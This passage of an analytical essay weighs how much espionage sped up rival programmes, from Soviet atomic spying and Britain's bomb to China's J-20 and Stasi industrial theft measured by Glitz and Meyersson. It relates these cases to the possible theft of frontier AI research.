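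In May 1945 a Soviet team that included Khariton went to Germany and found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that Kurchatov thought the find saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Dean's lower estimate of the time saved by everything Fuchs gave away is also a year. Large uranium deposits turned up in East Germany only in 1946. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the Soviet project, about half of them mining uranium or looking for it.

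The experimental reactor started in December 1946. The first plutonium production reactor followed in June 1948, and problems later forced the engineers to shut it down for a time. Kurchatov had originally aimed to have a bomb in 1947, and Beria had to write to Stalin that the project would miss its dates. The Soviet test came two years after Kurchatov's target, though still early enough to astonish the Americans.

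The Soviets had a detailed description of a working bomb about four years before they tested one. The stolen design brought the test forward only if Soviet designers would otherwise have finished after the plutonium was ready. Their weapons laboratory opened in the spring of 1946, a little over three years before the test. If its staff could have designed a working bomb themselves in three years, the stolen design saved them effort but no time. If they would have needed four years, it saved about eight months. The Americans completed their project in three and a half years, so it would not have been surprising if the Soviets had produced a design in three.

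The late plutonium also affects Gordin's argument about checking. Khariton's team could spend months verifying Fuchs's description without delaying the test, because the plutonium for the bomb was not ready yet. For the same reason, the months the description saved them may not have made the test happen any sooner.

Stolen information about plants and reactors could have helped more, because it concerned how to produce the material itself, but it is hard to tell how much it did. Kurchatov had been working on his reactor since 1943, and he started it almost exactly four years after the Americans started theirs. The Soviets had designs of the Oak Ridge plant and reports from both Fuchs and Hall on ways to separate uranium, yet they produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Without the reports it might have taken even longer, but a good description of a plant clearly left most of the work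 to do. Even Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos, did not test a bomb until 1952.

### The warning about plutonium

The best argument for a larger saving is that Fuchs and Hall both warned Soviet scientists that the simplest type of bomb does not work with plutonium, which is easier to obtain than highly enriched uranium. Both also told them about the more complicated type that does work. Soviet scientists could not have measured the property that causes the problem, because they had no plutonium. Gordin, who plays down most of the stolen material, considers the warning crucial.

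*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* connects the warning to the shortage of ore. The West controlled the best uranium, and the Soviets' ore was poor. They could make plutonium from it, but enriching enough of it for a bomb would have been slower and more expensive. By explaining how to build a plutonium bomb, the spies showed the Soviets how to make the best use of their ore. Groves's control of uranium would have delayed the Soviets longer if his project had also kept its secrets.

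This is a strong argument, but the Soviets would probably have built plutonium reactors in any case, since they, like the Americans, pursued every route to a bomb at once. Without the spies, they might not have learned early that plutonium from their reactors would need a different bomb design. How much time this warning saved depends on when they would have discovered the problem themselves.

The Soviets were well prepared to discover the problem. One of their physicists, Georgii Flerov, had helped discover spontaneous fission, which causes it, in 1940. Once the experimental reactor was running at the end of 1946, it might have yielded enough plutonium for a measurement. If they had discovered the problem in 1947, they would have had about two years to change the design before the material for a bomb was ready, and might have lost little or no time. But if they had discovered it only after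 the production reactor started in June 1948, they would have had about a year, and the test would probably have been delayed.

The availability of enriched uranium roughly limits how much later the Soviets would have tested a bomb without espionage. According to Holloway, their first bomb would have been a simple uranium one if the enriched material had been available sooner. They first had some in 1951, so they could probably have tested such a bomb in 1951 or 1952 even with no progress on plutonium. Holloway gives the same years for a bomb without espionage.

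The limit is not firm. A project stuck on plutonium might have put more people into enrichment and finished sooner. But stolen reports on enrichment may have helped the Soviets reach that stage by 1951. If so, the limit without espionage would be later. Still, a saving of between a few months and two years fits the known dates better than three years does. It also seems more likely than no saving, which would require the Soviets to have discovered the plutonium problem early and solved it without a serious mistake.

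### Uncertainty and dead ends

Gordin accepts that even if the Soviets saved no time, they "surely saved much uncertainty". A rival without stolen information might make all the right choices anyway, in which case stealing it would have gained the rival nothing. But the rival might also choose badly and lose years, and theft is valuable partly because it removes that risk.

Copying a proven design can save substantial time on average by removing the risk of a failed test. The Soviets had only one bomb in August 1949, and they used it in the test. Suppose that an untried design of their own had a one in three chance of failing, and that a failure would have meant waiting a year for more plutonium and a corrected design. If a copy of the American bomb was certain to work, copying it saved them four months on average, though in two cases out of three it would have saved nothing. A historian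 might well conclude that the theft made no difference, although the Soviets were right to value it highly in advance.

Stalin chose to follow the American approach because he thought it was the fastest and most reliable. Khariton said the team copied the American bomb because relations with the United States were getting worse and it wanted to start with something it already knew would work. In September 1951, two years after their first test, the Soviets tested a bomb almost twice as powerful, which suggests that by then they could improve on what they had copied.

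Even a short gain in time or confidence can have large political effects. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* gives the example of Korea. In 1948 Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South because he feared the Americans would intervene. In 1950 he agreed, partly because he believed his new bomb would deter them. Gordin also thinks the bomb may have been a major motive for the attack, but warns that the evidence is unclear without the North Korean archives.

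The Soviet scientists who objected to the intelligence officers' claims in the 1990s readily admitted that the stolen material had kept them from pursuing approaches that would have failed, but said it had left many questions for them to answer themselves. Knowing which approach had worked for the Americans was especially useful because the Soviets were short of uranium and could not risk wasting it.

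Stolen material can also mislead a project, as happened with the much more powerful hydrogen bomb. In 1948 Fuchs passed on ideas that scientists had discussed at a Los Alamos meeting two years earlier. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that the Soviet leadership responded by setting up two groups, one under Yakov Zeldovich that received the intelligence and one under Igor Tamm that did not.

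The American ideas were misleading. Tamm's group checked the calculations for the design from Zeldovich's group and concluded that the design would not work. Andrei Sakharov, a member of Tamm's group, then proposed a different design. Both groups worked on it, and the Soviet Union successfully tested a bomb based on it in August 1953. Nobody has established how much time Zeldovich's group lost. Fuchs had accurately reported what the Americans believed in 1946, but they were wrong, and he had left Los Alamos before they found out.

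## What the recipient must already know and own

Klaus Fuchs helped two countries build an atomic bomb. He passed papers to Soviet agents, and after the war he worked on the British bomb. Britain took about a year longer than the Soviet Union, though it should have had the easier time if knowledge in people's heads is worth much more than knowledge on paper.

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi compared these and other projects in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) to see how much about building a nuclear weapon can be learned from documents. They concluded that copying a bomb partly requires reinventing it. The dates in the table come from MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), which reprints the study.

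| Programme | Start | First successful test | Duration | Veterans of an earlier programme | Tried to copy a design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | July 1945 | About 3½ years | None existed | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | October 1952 | 5 years | Yes | Yes |
| Livermore (US) | September 1952 | March 1955 | 2½ years | A few | No |
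| France | 1955 | February 1960 | 5 years | None who had designed weapons | No evidence of it |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 years | No | No |

### Britain and the Soviet Union

More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. After the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended the collaboration, they compiled a working manual from memory because they had left their written records behind. Fuchs was especially helpful because spying had given him an outstanding memory of the work and, unlike his colleagues, he had taken some papers with him.

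The team could list the bomb's components and explain its principle, but nobody on it had worked on every part of the project. They could also know what a finished part looked like without knowing how to make it. For instance, none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode. In 1944, planners expected reactors and weapons together to need fewer than 400 research staff. By early 1952, the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons.

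Britain also ended up with a different design. The team thought it unsafe for a bomber to take off with a complete weapon and wanted the crew to finish assembling it in flight. That created new risks, so the project's leader, William Penney, changed the design in 1950. The team changed it again in 1951.

The Soviet project had nobody from Los Alamos. When Yuli Khariton requested 70 people to staff the weapons laboratory, officials asked why he needed so many, but he turned out to need many times that number. His physicists knew little about manufacturing, so in 1948 an experienced mechanical engineer became his deputy and took over the engineering. The bomb they built differed only slightly from the American one.

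The dates do not show whether people or papers help more, because too much else differed. Stalin gave his project whatever it needed, whereas the British project had to compete with other parts of the government for skilled staff and had less to spend on producing plutonium. The Soviets also had drawings but nobody to ask about them, while the British had people to ask but had to repeat experiments because the detailed results were still at Los Alamos. No country in the table had both full records and a large group of veterans, so nobody knows how quickly a country with both could have built a bomb.

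The British case shows that a recipient who hires veterans still has much work to do. By 1945, Los Alamos had divided its work among about 3,000 technical staff, so even twenty well-placed people had seen only part of it.

### Livermore's failed tests

In September 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California. Livermore could draw on the national stock of uranium and plutonium, so this case avoids the biggest complication in the others, the need to produce those materials. Staff with the right clearances could also read everything Los Alamos had written down.

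Few of Livermore's staff had ever designed a nuclear weapon. The core of the laboratory was about 40 people from Berkeley, about 20 of them physicists who had recently finished their doctorates. Livermore's founder, Edward Teller, had spent the war on hydrogen bomb research rather than the practical design of atomic bombs. Relations with Los Alamos were bad, which made it harder to work with its staff in person.

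Livermore's first two tests, on 31 March and 11 April 1953, failed. The first explosion was so weak that it left the bomb's tower standing. A hydrogen bomb test in April 1954 released less than a tenth of the expected energy. The laboratory's first success came in March 1955, 30 months after it opened.

Livermore's failures show what can happen when newcomers depart from a written design. They are weak evidence that documents are not enough, because Livermore had deliberately chosen not to copy Los Alamos. Both of its 1953 bombs used an unusual uranium compound instead of metal, apparently in the hope of making atomic weapons smaller. The Soviet Union and Britain, which stayed closer to the American design, both succeeded at the first attempt.

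They also had more reason to be careful than a laboratory that can draw on a national stockpile and keep testing after two failures in a fortnight. A country with enough plutonium for only one bomb will check everything it can before using it.

Livermore may still be a better guide to AI than the Soviet project. A company that obtains a competitor's research notes would probably use them to improve a model of its own design rather than to reproduce the competitor's model exactly. It would then have to judge which advice still holds under different conditions, which Livermore's staff did not yet have the experience to do.

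### Pakistan and Iraq

According to news reports that Dennis cites with some caution, China gave Pakistan blueprints for a bomb in 1982, along with enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons. American officials have said the design was detailed, and it was reportedly for a missile warhead that China had tested successfully in 1966. One American official reportedly compared the design to a cookbook, which "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". By one account that MacKenzie quotes, Pakistan still needed several years to master the technique that sets off such a bomb.

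The evidence is too thin to support Dennis's conclusion that the gift had a minimal effect on Pakistan's speed. Pakistan's programme was secret, and there is no reliable public date for its first usable weapon or for when it would have had one without Chinese help. A country that takes several years with a design might have taken many more without it. But if the uranium came with the blueprints, a shortage of material cannot explain why the first bombs took so long.

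Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, which began in the mid-1970s, tested how far money could make up for missing experience. Iraqi scientists searched the open literature thoroughly and bought furnaces, presses and high-speed measuring equipment from Western companies. The international inspectors who dismantled the programme after the 1991 Gulf War found at least five bomb designs, each better than the one before, but no final practical design.

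A lack of skilled people was the main weakness of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, but it explains only part of the delay. Israel bombed the programme's reactor in 1981, which forced Iraq to concentrate on enriching uranium, a harder way to get material for a bomb.

### Copying as partial reinvention

MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that documents are easy to copy, but that a recipient without long contact with someone experienced has to create the tacit knowledge afresh. They see no reason in principle why this should be easier the second time. If they are right, countries should struggle to build a nuclear bomb even with good documents, and their copies should differ from the original. The historical record broadly fits both predictions.

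They found the same pattern inside the American programme. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, thought three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the bomb's theoretical problems. Much of the laboratory's later growth came from engineering tasks the physicists had not foreseen.

Decades later, nuclear weapons designers used computer programs of up to a million lines to simulate an explosion, but still considered a prediction "pretty good" if it came within 25% of the energy actually released. They told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a new colleague needed about five years to become useful. One had tried and failed to put everything he knew into a secret textbook.

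MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged weaknesses in this evidence. Some of the designers were campaigning against a nuclear test ban, so they had an interest in stressing how much depended on experience. The early physicists may have lacked knowledge that metallurgists and engineers could have written down for them. Nobody can separate the time these countries spent designing a bomb from the time they spent producing material for it.

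The hydrogen bomb also fits the argument less well. The United States took seven years to go from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union took four, Britain five and China three, and only France took longer, at eight. The designers thought that explicit knowledge was more useful for the hydrogen bomb than for the atomic bomb.

Another problem is that the study compares later projects with the original American one. Most of the countries that followed were poorer, and the Soviet Union had just been through a devastating war, so they might well have been slower even if documents had helped them a great deal.

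In an article for The Independent, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that people without experience might put together a crude device reasonably quickly if they were prepared to take short cuts. Knowing that a bomb can work also helps, as does experience from related fields such as nuclear power.

The sociologist Benjamin Sims instead locates tacit knowledge in exchanges between people. MacKenzie and Spinardi's study gives this some support. Colleagues reviewed every design intensively before it went into production, and a Livermore designer told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached a full test. If good judgement comes partly from such criticism, a rival that hires one designer gets less than it might expect, because the colleagues who corrected his mistakes stay behind. But a rival with its own experienced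 team could criticise stolen ideas in the same way.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 Livermore began a secret experiment to find out whether a few capable physicists could design a credible nuclear weapon from unclassified sources alone. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) reports that the laboratory recruited three physicists with new doctorates and chose them because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons. When they wanted to run a test, they described it in writing, and an intermediary passed the description to anonymous bomb designers, who calculated the result and sent it back.

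The three submitted their final design in 1967, after three years of part-time work. A Livermore weapons designer eventually told them that their bomb would have produced an explosion of the same order of magnitude as the one at Hiroshima.

Nobody built the bomb, so the experiment did not test the manufacturing skills that had given Britain and the Soviet Union so much trouble. The three also had expert answers to their questions, which a real newcomer would not have. Still, the result suggests that good physicists could work out a basic design without stealing one. A stolen design would have saved such a team a few years of work by three people, far less than the effort of making the parts and the material.

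### Why close rivals can use more of what they steal

Iraq could not buy absorptive capacity, an organisation's ability to recognise, check and use outside knowledge. The term comes from the management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, who argued around 1990 that this ability depends mostly on what an organisation already knows. A company's own research therefore not only produces new results but also keeps its staff able to understand other people's.

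Suppose a stolen message contains advice to lower a certain setting halfway through a process. Engineers who already run a similar process know what the setting does, can guess why lowering it might help, and have the equipment to try it. A newcomer may not notice the advice among thousands of other sentences, and has no equipment to try it on even if they do.

*The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development* (Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano, 2019) applies the idea to whole countries. Between the 1950s and the 1990s, Japan and South Korea caught up with the West partly through "know-how" contracts, which gave their companies blueprints, access to foreign manufacturing methods, and staff exchanges. A country that steals blueprints gets only part of what these contracts provided.

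Absorptive capacity implies that close rivals gain most from the newest discoveries. Suppose a laboratory's forum describes its ten latest techniques, all unknown to its competitors. A close rival might be able to use nine of them, while a company halfway to the frontier might be able to use five and a beginner one.

The ranking can change if the thief takes everything the laboratory knows. Suppose the laboratory uses 100 techniques. The close rival already has 90 and can use nine of the ten it lacks. The company halfway there lacks 50 and can use half of them, or 25. The beginner lacks 90 but can use only a tenth of them, or nine. The company in the middle now gains the most, because it lacks many techniques and is able to use a fair share of them. Stealing a forum about current work is more like taking the ten newest techniques than taking all 100, although the discussions would also reveal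 some older ones.

The time a recipient saves depends on how long it would have taken to find the techniques itself, as well as on how many it can use. A close rival might have found its nine techniques within a few months, while the company in the middle might have needed years to find its 25. Cheung and colleagues cite a 1985 assessment that fits this pattern, in which the CIA judged that stolen Western technology could shorten Soviet weapons research by up to two years for projects at an advanced stage and up to five years for projects at an earlier one. Those figures cover stolen hardware as well as documents.

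The rival that can use the largest share of stolen knowledge may therefore not save the most months. Which effect is stronger has to be measured. In East Germany, the sectors nearest the Western frontier gained the most from industrial espionage.

### Battleships and jet fighters

How much a recipient must already know also depends on what it is trying to build. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that advanced weapons have become much harder to copy over the past 150 years because of their growing complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million. Each additional part can interfere with many others, so the number of things that can go wrong grows much faster than the number of parts.

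Gilli and Gilli think this has two effects. First, an imitator needs more specialised skills and equipment before it can begin. During the First World War, car makers could switch to building aircraft engines. When the Soviet Union later learned from the John Walker spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, it could not use the information because its milling machines were not accurate enough. Second, the knowledge spreads across thousands of people, none of whom understands the whole system. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35.

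Even the original maker can lose such knowledge. When the United States needed more of a secret material to refurbish its warheads, it had kept few records of how to make the material, and most of the experts had left. Making it again took ten years and more than $90 million. Better records might have helped, so the case is not only about tacit knowledge.

The paper's main evidence is a comparison between two rising powers. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, which had so many long-range guns that it made every older battleship obsolete. The German navy had received intelligence about the idea since 1903 but ignored it, and its leaders had held back research on the engines and guns such a ship needed. Germany still built comparable ships within three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.3% of German shells hit their targets, compared with 2.45% of British shells.

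China had far more help in copying the F-22, an American stealth fighter. Between 2007 and 2011, its hackers took about 50 terabytes of data that included designs of American stealth aircraft. It also obtained the wreck of a stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia, and it spent about $22 billion on engine development between 2010 and 2015. China began work on its own stealth fighter, the J-20, in the late 1990s and put it into service in 2017. The F-22 had also taken about 20 years. According to Gilli and Gilli, the J-20 was still inferior to the F-22, with weaker engines and features that made it easier to detect.

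They also argue that China saved little money, putting the J-20's cost advantage at 14 to 20%. But the prices they quote, $100 to $120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, imply a saving of 16 to 30%.

More importantly, the theft may still have saved China time. When work on the J-20 began, China's own experience of building combat aircraft was limited to Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Without foreign help, it might have needed 30 years to produce a worse aircraft. Gilli and Gilli compare China with the United States, which suits their question of whether China can catch up cheaply, but that comparison doesn't show how much later the J-20 would have arrived without the stolen data.

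Germany and China also started with different industrial strengths. Gilli and Gilli describe both as having little relevant experience, and Germany had built few modern warships. But its steel and chemical industries were among the best in the world. Six inches of armour from the German company Krupp protected a ship about as well as eight inches of British armour. China had no comparable strength in jet engines, the part of the J-20 that gave it the most trouble. Germany's quick success may therefore owe as much to its existing industrial expertise as to the simplicity of battleships.

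### The critics and China's later record

The most common objection Gilli and Gilli received was that a country can copy anything if it wants to badly enough. Mauro Gilli replied, in an interview with the journalist Franz-Stefan Gady, that some techniques take a long time to master. China had been working on this type of engine since the 1980s, and its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests for reasons its engineers could not find.

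Another dispute concerned stealth. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), Gilli and Gilli pointed out that a lot of information about it was already available. In 1962 a Soviet physicist published the explanation of how to reduce radar reflections, and American engineering professors had been publishing technical details since the 1980s. Yet Gilli and Gilli thought the United States still had no equal in stealth. This suggests that text alone helps a country only a little, though other countries may also have spent less on stealth.

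*Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019) continued the debate in the journal that had published the original article, with a response from two critics and a reply from Gilli and Gilli. Any such disagreement depends partly on what counts as success. An aircraft that falls short of the F-22 has failed as a copy, but it may still change the military balance if China can build enough of them.

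China's later record supports a middle position. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) credits the strategy of absorbing foreign technology with most of the Chinese military's current capabilities, but lists the difficulty of copying advanced technologies among the strategy's limits. Cheung and colleagues likewise think that foreign technology, together with a growing ability to absorb it, did the most to revive China's defence industry. The National Interest's *China’s New Sixth-Generation Fighter Jet Matters* describes Chinese aircraft electronics as comparable to those of the F-22 and F-35, though still behind them. In 2019, Gilli and Gilli saw little reason to believe that China was succeeding in this area.

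China thus came closer to the American level than a reader of the 2019 article might have expected, although Gilli and Gilli never said China was bound to fail. It is unclear how much of this progress came from theft. China also bought foreign equipment, licensed designs, hired foreign experts and worked with Western companies, all of which built the skills that made stolen designs more useful.

### Whether frontier AI is more like a jet or an idea

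Some of what an AI company knows can be stated briefly, like the idea behind the transformer. A competent engineer who hears such an idea can write a program to try it. Testing it on a small model costs much less than testing a jet engine. If a rival obtains the program itself, its copy is exact, whereas two factories working from the same drawing may produce slightly different turbine blades.

AI equipment is also less specialised than the equipment used to produce modern weapons. The same chips can train many different models, and engineers can take much of their skill from one AI company to another. In this respect AI resembles industry in the age of the Dreadnought, when a company good at one thing could quickly become good at another.

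A complete frontier model is more like a jet. Its developers have to make the data, model design, training settings and thousands of chips work together, and a change to one can spoil another. Some faults appear only in a full-sized training run, when they are expensive to fix. Gilli told Gady that even a perfect aircraft component may corrode faster because of the part next to it. Similarly, a training method that works well with one company's data may have no effect or do harm with another's.

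How much a rival gains depends on what it is missing. A company that already trains frontier models can try a stolen idea in place of one part of its working system. It may have to adjust the idea, but it has the staff and computers to find out quickly whether it helps. For this company, a good idea from a stolen forum is close to the compact kind of knowledge that spread easily in 1906.

A company that has never trained a large model needs the whole system, including many things that experienced staff no longer discuss. Even excellent notes would leave it with most of the work to do, and it would also need enough chips to learn from its own failures. Livermore needed 30 months and several failed tests to produce a working bomb, even though it had full access to the written record and the government supplied its uranium and plutonium.

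## East German industrial espionage, measured sector by sector

East German spies stole from many industries at once and in very different amounts, so economists can compare industries that received a lot of stolen information with industries that received little. They can't make this comparison for a single bomb project or fighter programme, because it happens only once and nobody can see how it would have gone without the theft.

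*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) measures the effect of East German industrial espionage on productivity, sector by sector, from 1970 to 1989. It estimates that without espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War.

### The Stasi's register

The Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, was the country's secret police and foreign spy agency. Almost half of its agents in the West were stealing scientific and technical secrets, according to the historian Kristie Macrakis in *Seduced by Secrets*. One of them was Hans Rehder, a heavily indebted West German physicist who worked for the electronics companies Telefunken and AEG. He sold company documents to the Stasi for 28 years and was never caught. Early on, he told his handlers he had made an imprint of the key to the company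 archive.

When material arrived, Stasi evaluators recorded the date, the source and some content keywords in a database, then passed the material on to state companies and research institutes. The database survived the fall of the regime by luck. According to a draft that Glitz and Meyersson (2017) circulated under the same title, the Stasi logged 189,725 scientific and technical items from 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989. Half the informants delivered four items or fewer, while the most productive one, who worked at the East German embassy in Washington, delivered 5,344.

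To match items to industries, Glitz and Meyersson took the 2,000 most common keywords and assigned as many as they could to one or more of 16 industrial sectors. An item counted towards every sector its keywords were assigned to. For example, one item's keywords included "microelectronics", "plasma physics" and "crystal growing", so it counted once for electronics and once for chemicals. The method missed some obvious matches, such as an item about bucket-wheel excavators for open-pit mines, because none of its keywords was common enough to be on the list. The method placed 151,627 items, about 80% of the total. Roughly two-thirds of those concerned computers, electronics and office equipment.

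### The equation

The study measures total factor productivity, which is how much a sector produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Better technology can raise it, but giving each worker more machines does not by itself.

In slightly simplified notation, the main equation is:

ΔGⱼₜ = ρSⱼₜ + ηPⱼₜ − θGⱼₜ + λⱼ + πₜ + εⱼₜ

- Gⱼₜ is the productivity gap in sector j in year t. It is the natural logarithm of West German productivity divided by East German productivity. ΔGⱼₜ is the change in the gap over the next three years, and a negative value means that East Germany was catching up.
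- Sⱼₜ is the number of stolen items about the sector that arrived in the previous three years, for every million euros of the sector's East German output. The coefficient ρ is the effect of one more item per million euros.
- Pⱼₜ is West German patent applications per million euros of output, minus the East German figure. It stands in for research spending, for which no consistent records exist, and η is its effect.
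- θGⱼₜ allows for the tendency of sectors that are further behind to catch up faster.
- λⱼ covers lasting differences between sectors, such as a long decline in one of them, and πₜ covers events that affected every sector in the same year.
- εⱼₜ is whatever the other terms do not explain.

The equation looks three years ahead because a stolen document takes time to affect what a factory produces.

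The online appendix to Glitz and Meyersson's *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* gives ρ as −0.052. Suppose that West German companies in some sector are three times as productive as East German ones, and that the sector's East German output is €1 billion a year. Over three years, the Stasi obtains 1,400 more items about the sector than it otherwise would have, or 1.4 more per million euros of output. Multiplying 1.4 by −0.052 gives −0.073, so the logarithm of the productivity ratio falls by 0.073 over the next three years. The ratio itself falls by about 7%, so if nothing else changes, West German companies end up 2.79 times as productive instead of three times.

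An increase of 1.4 items is one standard deviation, a common measure of how much a quantity varies. ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany Would Have Been* (2022) reports the same result as a reduction of 7.3 percentage points.

The benefit of a single haul also fades, so a country has to keep stealing to maintain it. Stolen information brings a sector closer to the West, which leaves less catching up to do by other means. The appendix puts θ at 0.564, which implies that the 0.073 would shrink to about 0.032 after another three years. The true fading may be slower, because some of the apparent catching up probably comes from temporary errors in the productivity figures.

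The average East German sector received about 1.5 items of intelligence per million euros in any three-year period. If that flow had continued indefinitely, the coefficients imply that the gap between East and West would have been about 0.14 smaller than without espionage. Equivalently, the East-to-West ratio would have been about 13% lower without espionage, which is close to the published figure.

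The 13.3% is relative to East Germany's actual productivity, so if that was 40% of the West German level, it would have been about 35% without espionage. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) describes the same result as productivity about 15% higher than it would have been without spying, because it measures the gain from the lower level. It also gives Glitz and Meyersson's estimate of the total return, roughly €10 billion a year. The last head of East German foreign intelligence said that his service's operating budget in the late 1980s was 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks a year. Even if those figures leave out large costs, such as adapting what the spies brought home, the spying was probably very good value.

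### Did the spying cause the catching up?

A third factor may explain why a sector both received many stolen items and caught up quickly. For example, the Stasi might have sent more spies into industries that the government was already favouring with money and engineers. The progress attributed to espionage would then be due to ordinary investment. Espionage could also look less useful than it was, because when West German companies were inventing a lot, there was more to steal and the gap was also more likely to widen.

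Controlling for patents, the initial gap and lasting differences between sectors addresses part of this problem. But patents had no clear effect of their own in the main estimate, so they may be a poor measure of research.

Glitz and Meyersson therefore tried two ways of isolating changes in the flow that were unrelated to a sector's prospects. First, they used only the flow predicted from informants already active in 1970, assuming that their share of the reports and choice of subjects stayed the same. The Stasi could not have placed those informants in response to what happened to an industry in the 1980s. This gave a larger effect, −0.072.

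Second, they looked at productive informants who stopped reporting, perhaps because they retired or lost their jobs. A sector that loses its spies for such reasons should catch up more slowly. The estimate was −0.120, more than twice the main one. It would be too large if West German counterintelligence caught more spies in the industries that were about to advance fastest, but the researchers found no sign of that.

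They also checked whether the flow of stolen information predicted the gap between West Germany and 18 other developed economies, which had no access to the Stasi's files, and found no clear relationship. A clear relationship would probably have meant that the flow reflected something about West German industry rather than the effect of theft. Most of the narrowing between East and West Germany came from faster growth in the East and little from slower growth in the West, as one would expect if the stolen information was helping East German factories.

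The statistical evidence is weaker than these checks make it seem, because there are only 16 sectors. Glitz and Meyersson used a test suited to so few sectors and found that, if espionage had no effect, an estimate as far from zero as the main one would turn up about 1% of the time. For each of the two alternative methods, the figure is about 15%, too high for most economists to accept as firm evidence.

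The result also depends on how they measured the flow. The main equation divides the number of stolen items by the sector's output in the same year. If output fell temporarily, the flow per million euros would look high, and the recovery that followed would look like a benefit of espionage. Dividing by output three years earlier avoids this problem, and the estimate falls only slightly, to −0.041. But when they divided by the number of workers, or did not divide at all, they could not distinguish the effect from zero.

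Espionage probably helped, since several quite different methods yield a positive effect. The size of the effect is much less certain, and the data can't support a figure as precise as 13.3%. The 2017 draft used somewhat different productivity measures and reported a smaller overall effect.

### Which items and industries mattered

A few very good items accounted for most of the benefit. From 1980, Stasi evaluators graded many items on a scale from one to five, rating only 2.8% of these "very valuable" and about two-thirds average. The "very valuable" items had by far the largest effect per item.

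The evaluators usually graded an item within a few months of its arrival, too early to know how useful it would be to a factory. They could therefore recognise some of the best material in advance, but not consistently. In the draft's results, items with a low grade were also associated with faster catching up, while those rated "valuable", the second-best grade, were not.

Industries closer to the West German level gained more from each item of stolen information. Glitz and Meyersson attribute this to absorptive capacity, meaning that engineers nearly as advanced as their Western counterparts could make better use of what the spies brought them.

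That is plausible, but the sectors closest to West Germany were not the high-technology industries. By the appendix's measure, the closest four were energy and water supply, oil refining, mining, and food and tobacco. They also received some of the fewest items for their output, about 0.2 per million euros, compared with 5.3 in electronics. The first few items about an industry may be worth more than later ones, regardless of what its engineers know. The study cannot easily separate the two explanations, so it is weaker evidence than it first appears that close rivals gain most.

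### Less research at home

Spying seems to have displaced some of East Germany's own research. According to the appendix, each additional stolen item per million euros of output was associated with 0.144 fewer East German patent applications per million euros over the next three years. An increase of 1.4 items would therefore mean about 0.2 fewer applications, compared with an average of about 0.3 per sector. The two alternative methods gave larger reductions, but only the one based on the informants of 1970 was statistically significant.

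Patents can fall without engineers doing less work, because a team that spends a year getting a stolen design to function may learn a great deal and have nothing to patent. The Stasi counted avoided research as a benefit and estimated the savings at about 75 million East German marks.

But a country that copies for long enough may lose the ability to innovate. In an article that OODA Loop excerpted, Meyersson calls espionage "a way to keep up" and adds, "It's not a strategy to become a world leader." Macrakis goes further, arguing that East Germany's own innovation suffered as the state put more and more resources into stealing technology.

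Theft could thus save a rival company time at first but slow it down later. Suppose stolen notes let it skip six months of experiments. It reaches its next product sooner, but its staff have not learned what those experiments would have taught them. If the notes then stop coming, the following product may take longer to develop. Glitz and Meyersson's data show the fall in patenting but cannot show how large this later delay was.

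### The 1-megabit chip

East Germany's best-known attempt to turn stolen secrets into an industry was the U61000, a one-megabit memory chip. Earlier, by 1970, its engineers had taken apart and reproduced more than a dozen Western computers, including the IBM 360, one of the most important mainframes of the 1960s. By 1973 the state company Robotron was making 80 to 100 computers a year.

The chip was a much harder job. Carl Zeiss Jena, the optics company working on it, had more help from spies than almost any other company could get, because the Stasi had a branch office on its premises. In November 1986 Zeiss's director, Wolfgang Biermann, asked the Stasi to deliver documents and samples of a 1-megabit chip in 1987.

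The deliveries Macrakis found in the register came in 1988. In May, an informant code-named Zelter supplied information on how to manufacture highly integrated circuits, and in June he supplied a memory chip. On 3 September another informant, Joker, obtained the technology for the 1-megabit chip. According to the register, the material only partly fulfilled Biermann's request.

Biermann presented the first samples of the U61000 to Erich Honecker, East Germany's leader, on 12 September 1988. Joker's delivery had arrived only nine days earlier, so it can hardly have contributed to the samples, though it might have helped with later production.

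Japanese companies had been making 1-megabit chips in large numbers since about 1986, so East Germany was only about two years behind, judging by its first samples. But it had made only trial quantities when the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, and it never reached mass production. A laboratory can show that a design works with a handful of good chips, but making millions at a price customers will pay takes precise equipment and reliable suppliers. The Western trade embargo kept much of that equipment out of East Germany, and spies could not obtain everything a whole industry needed.

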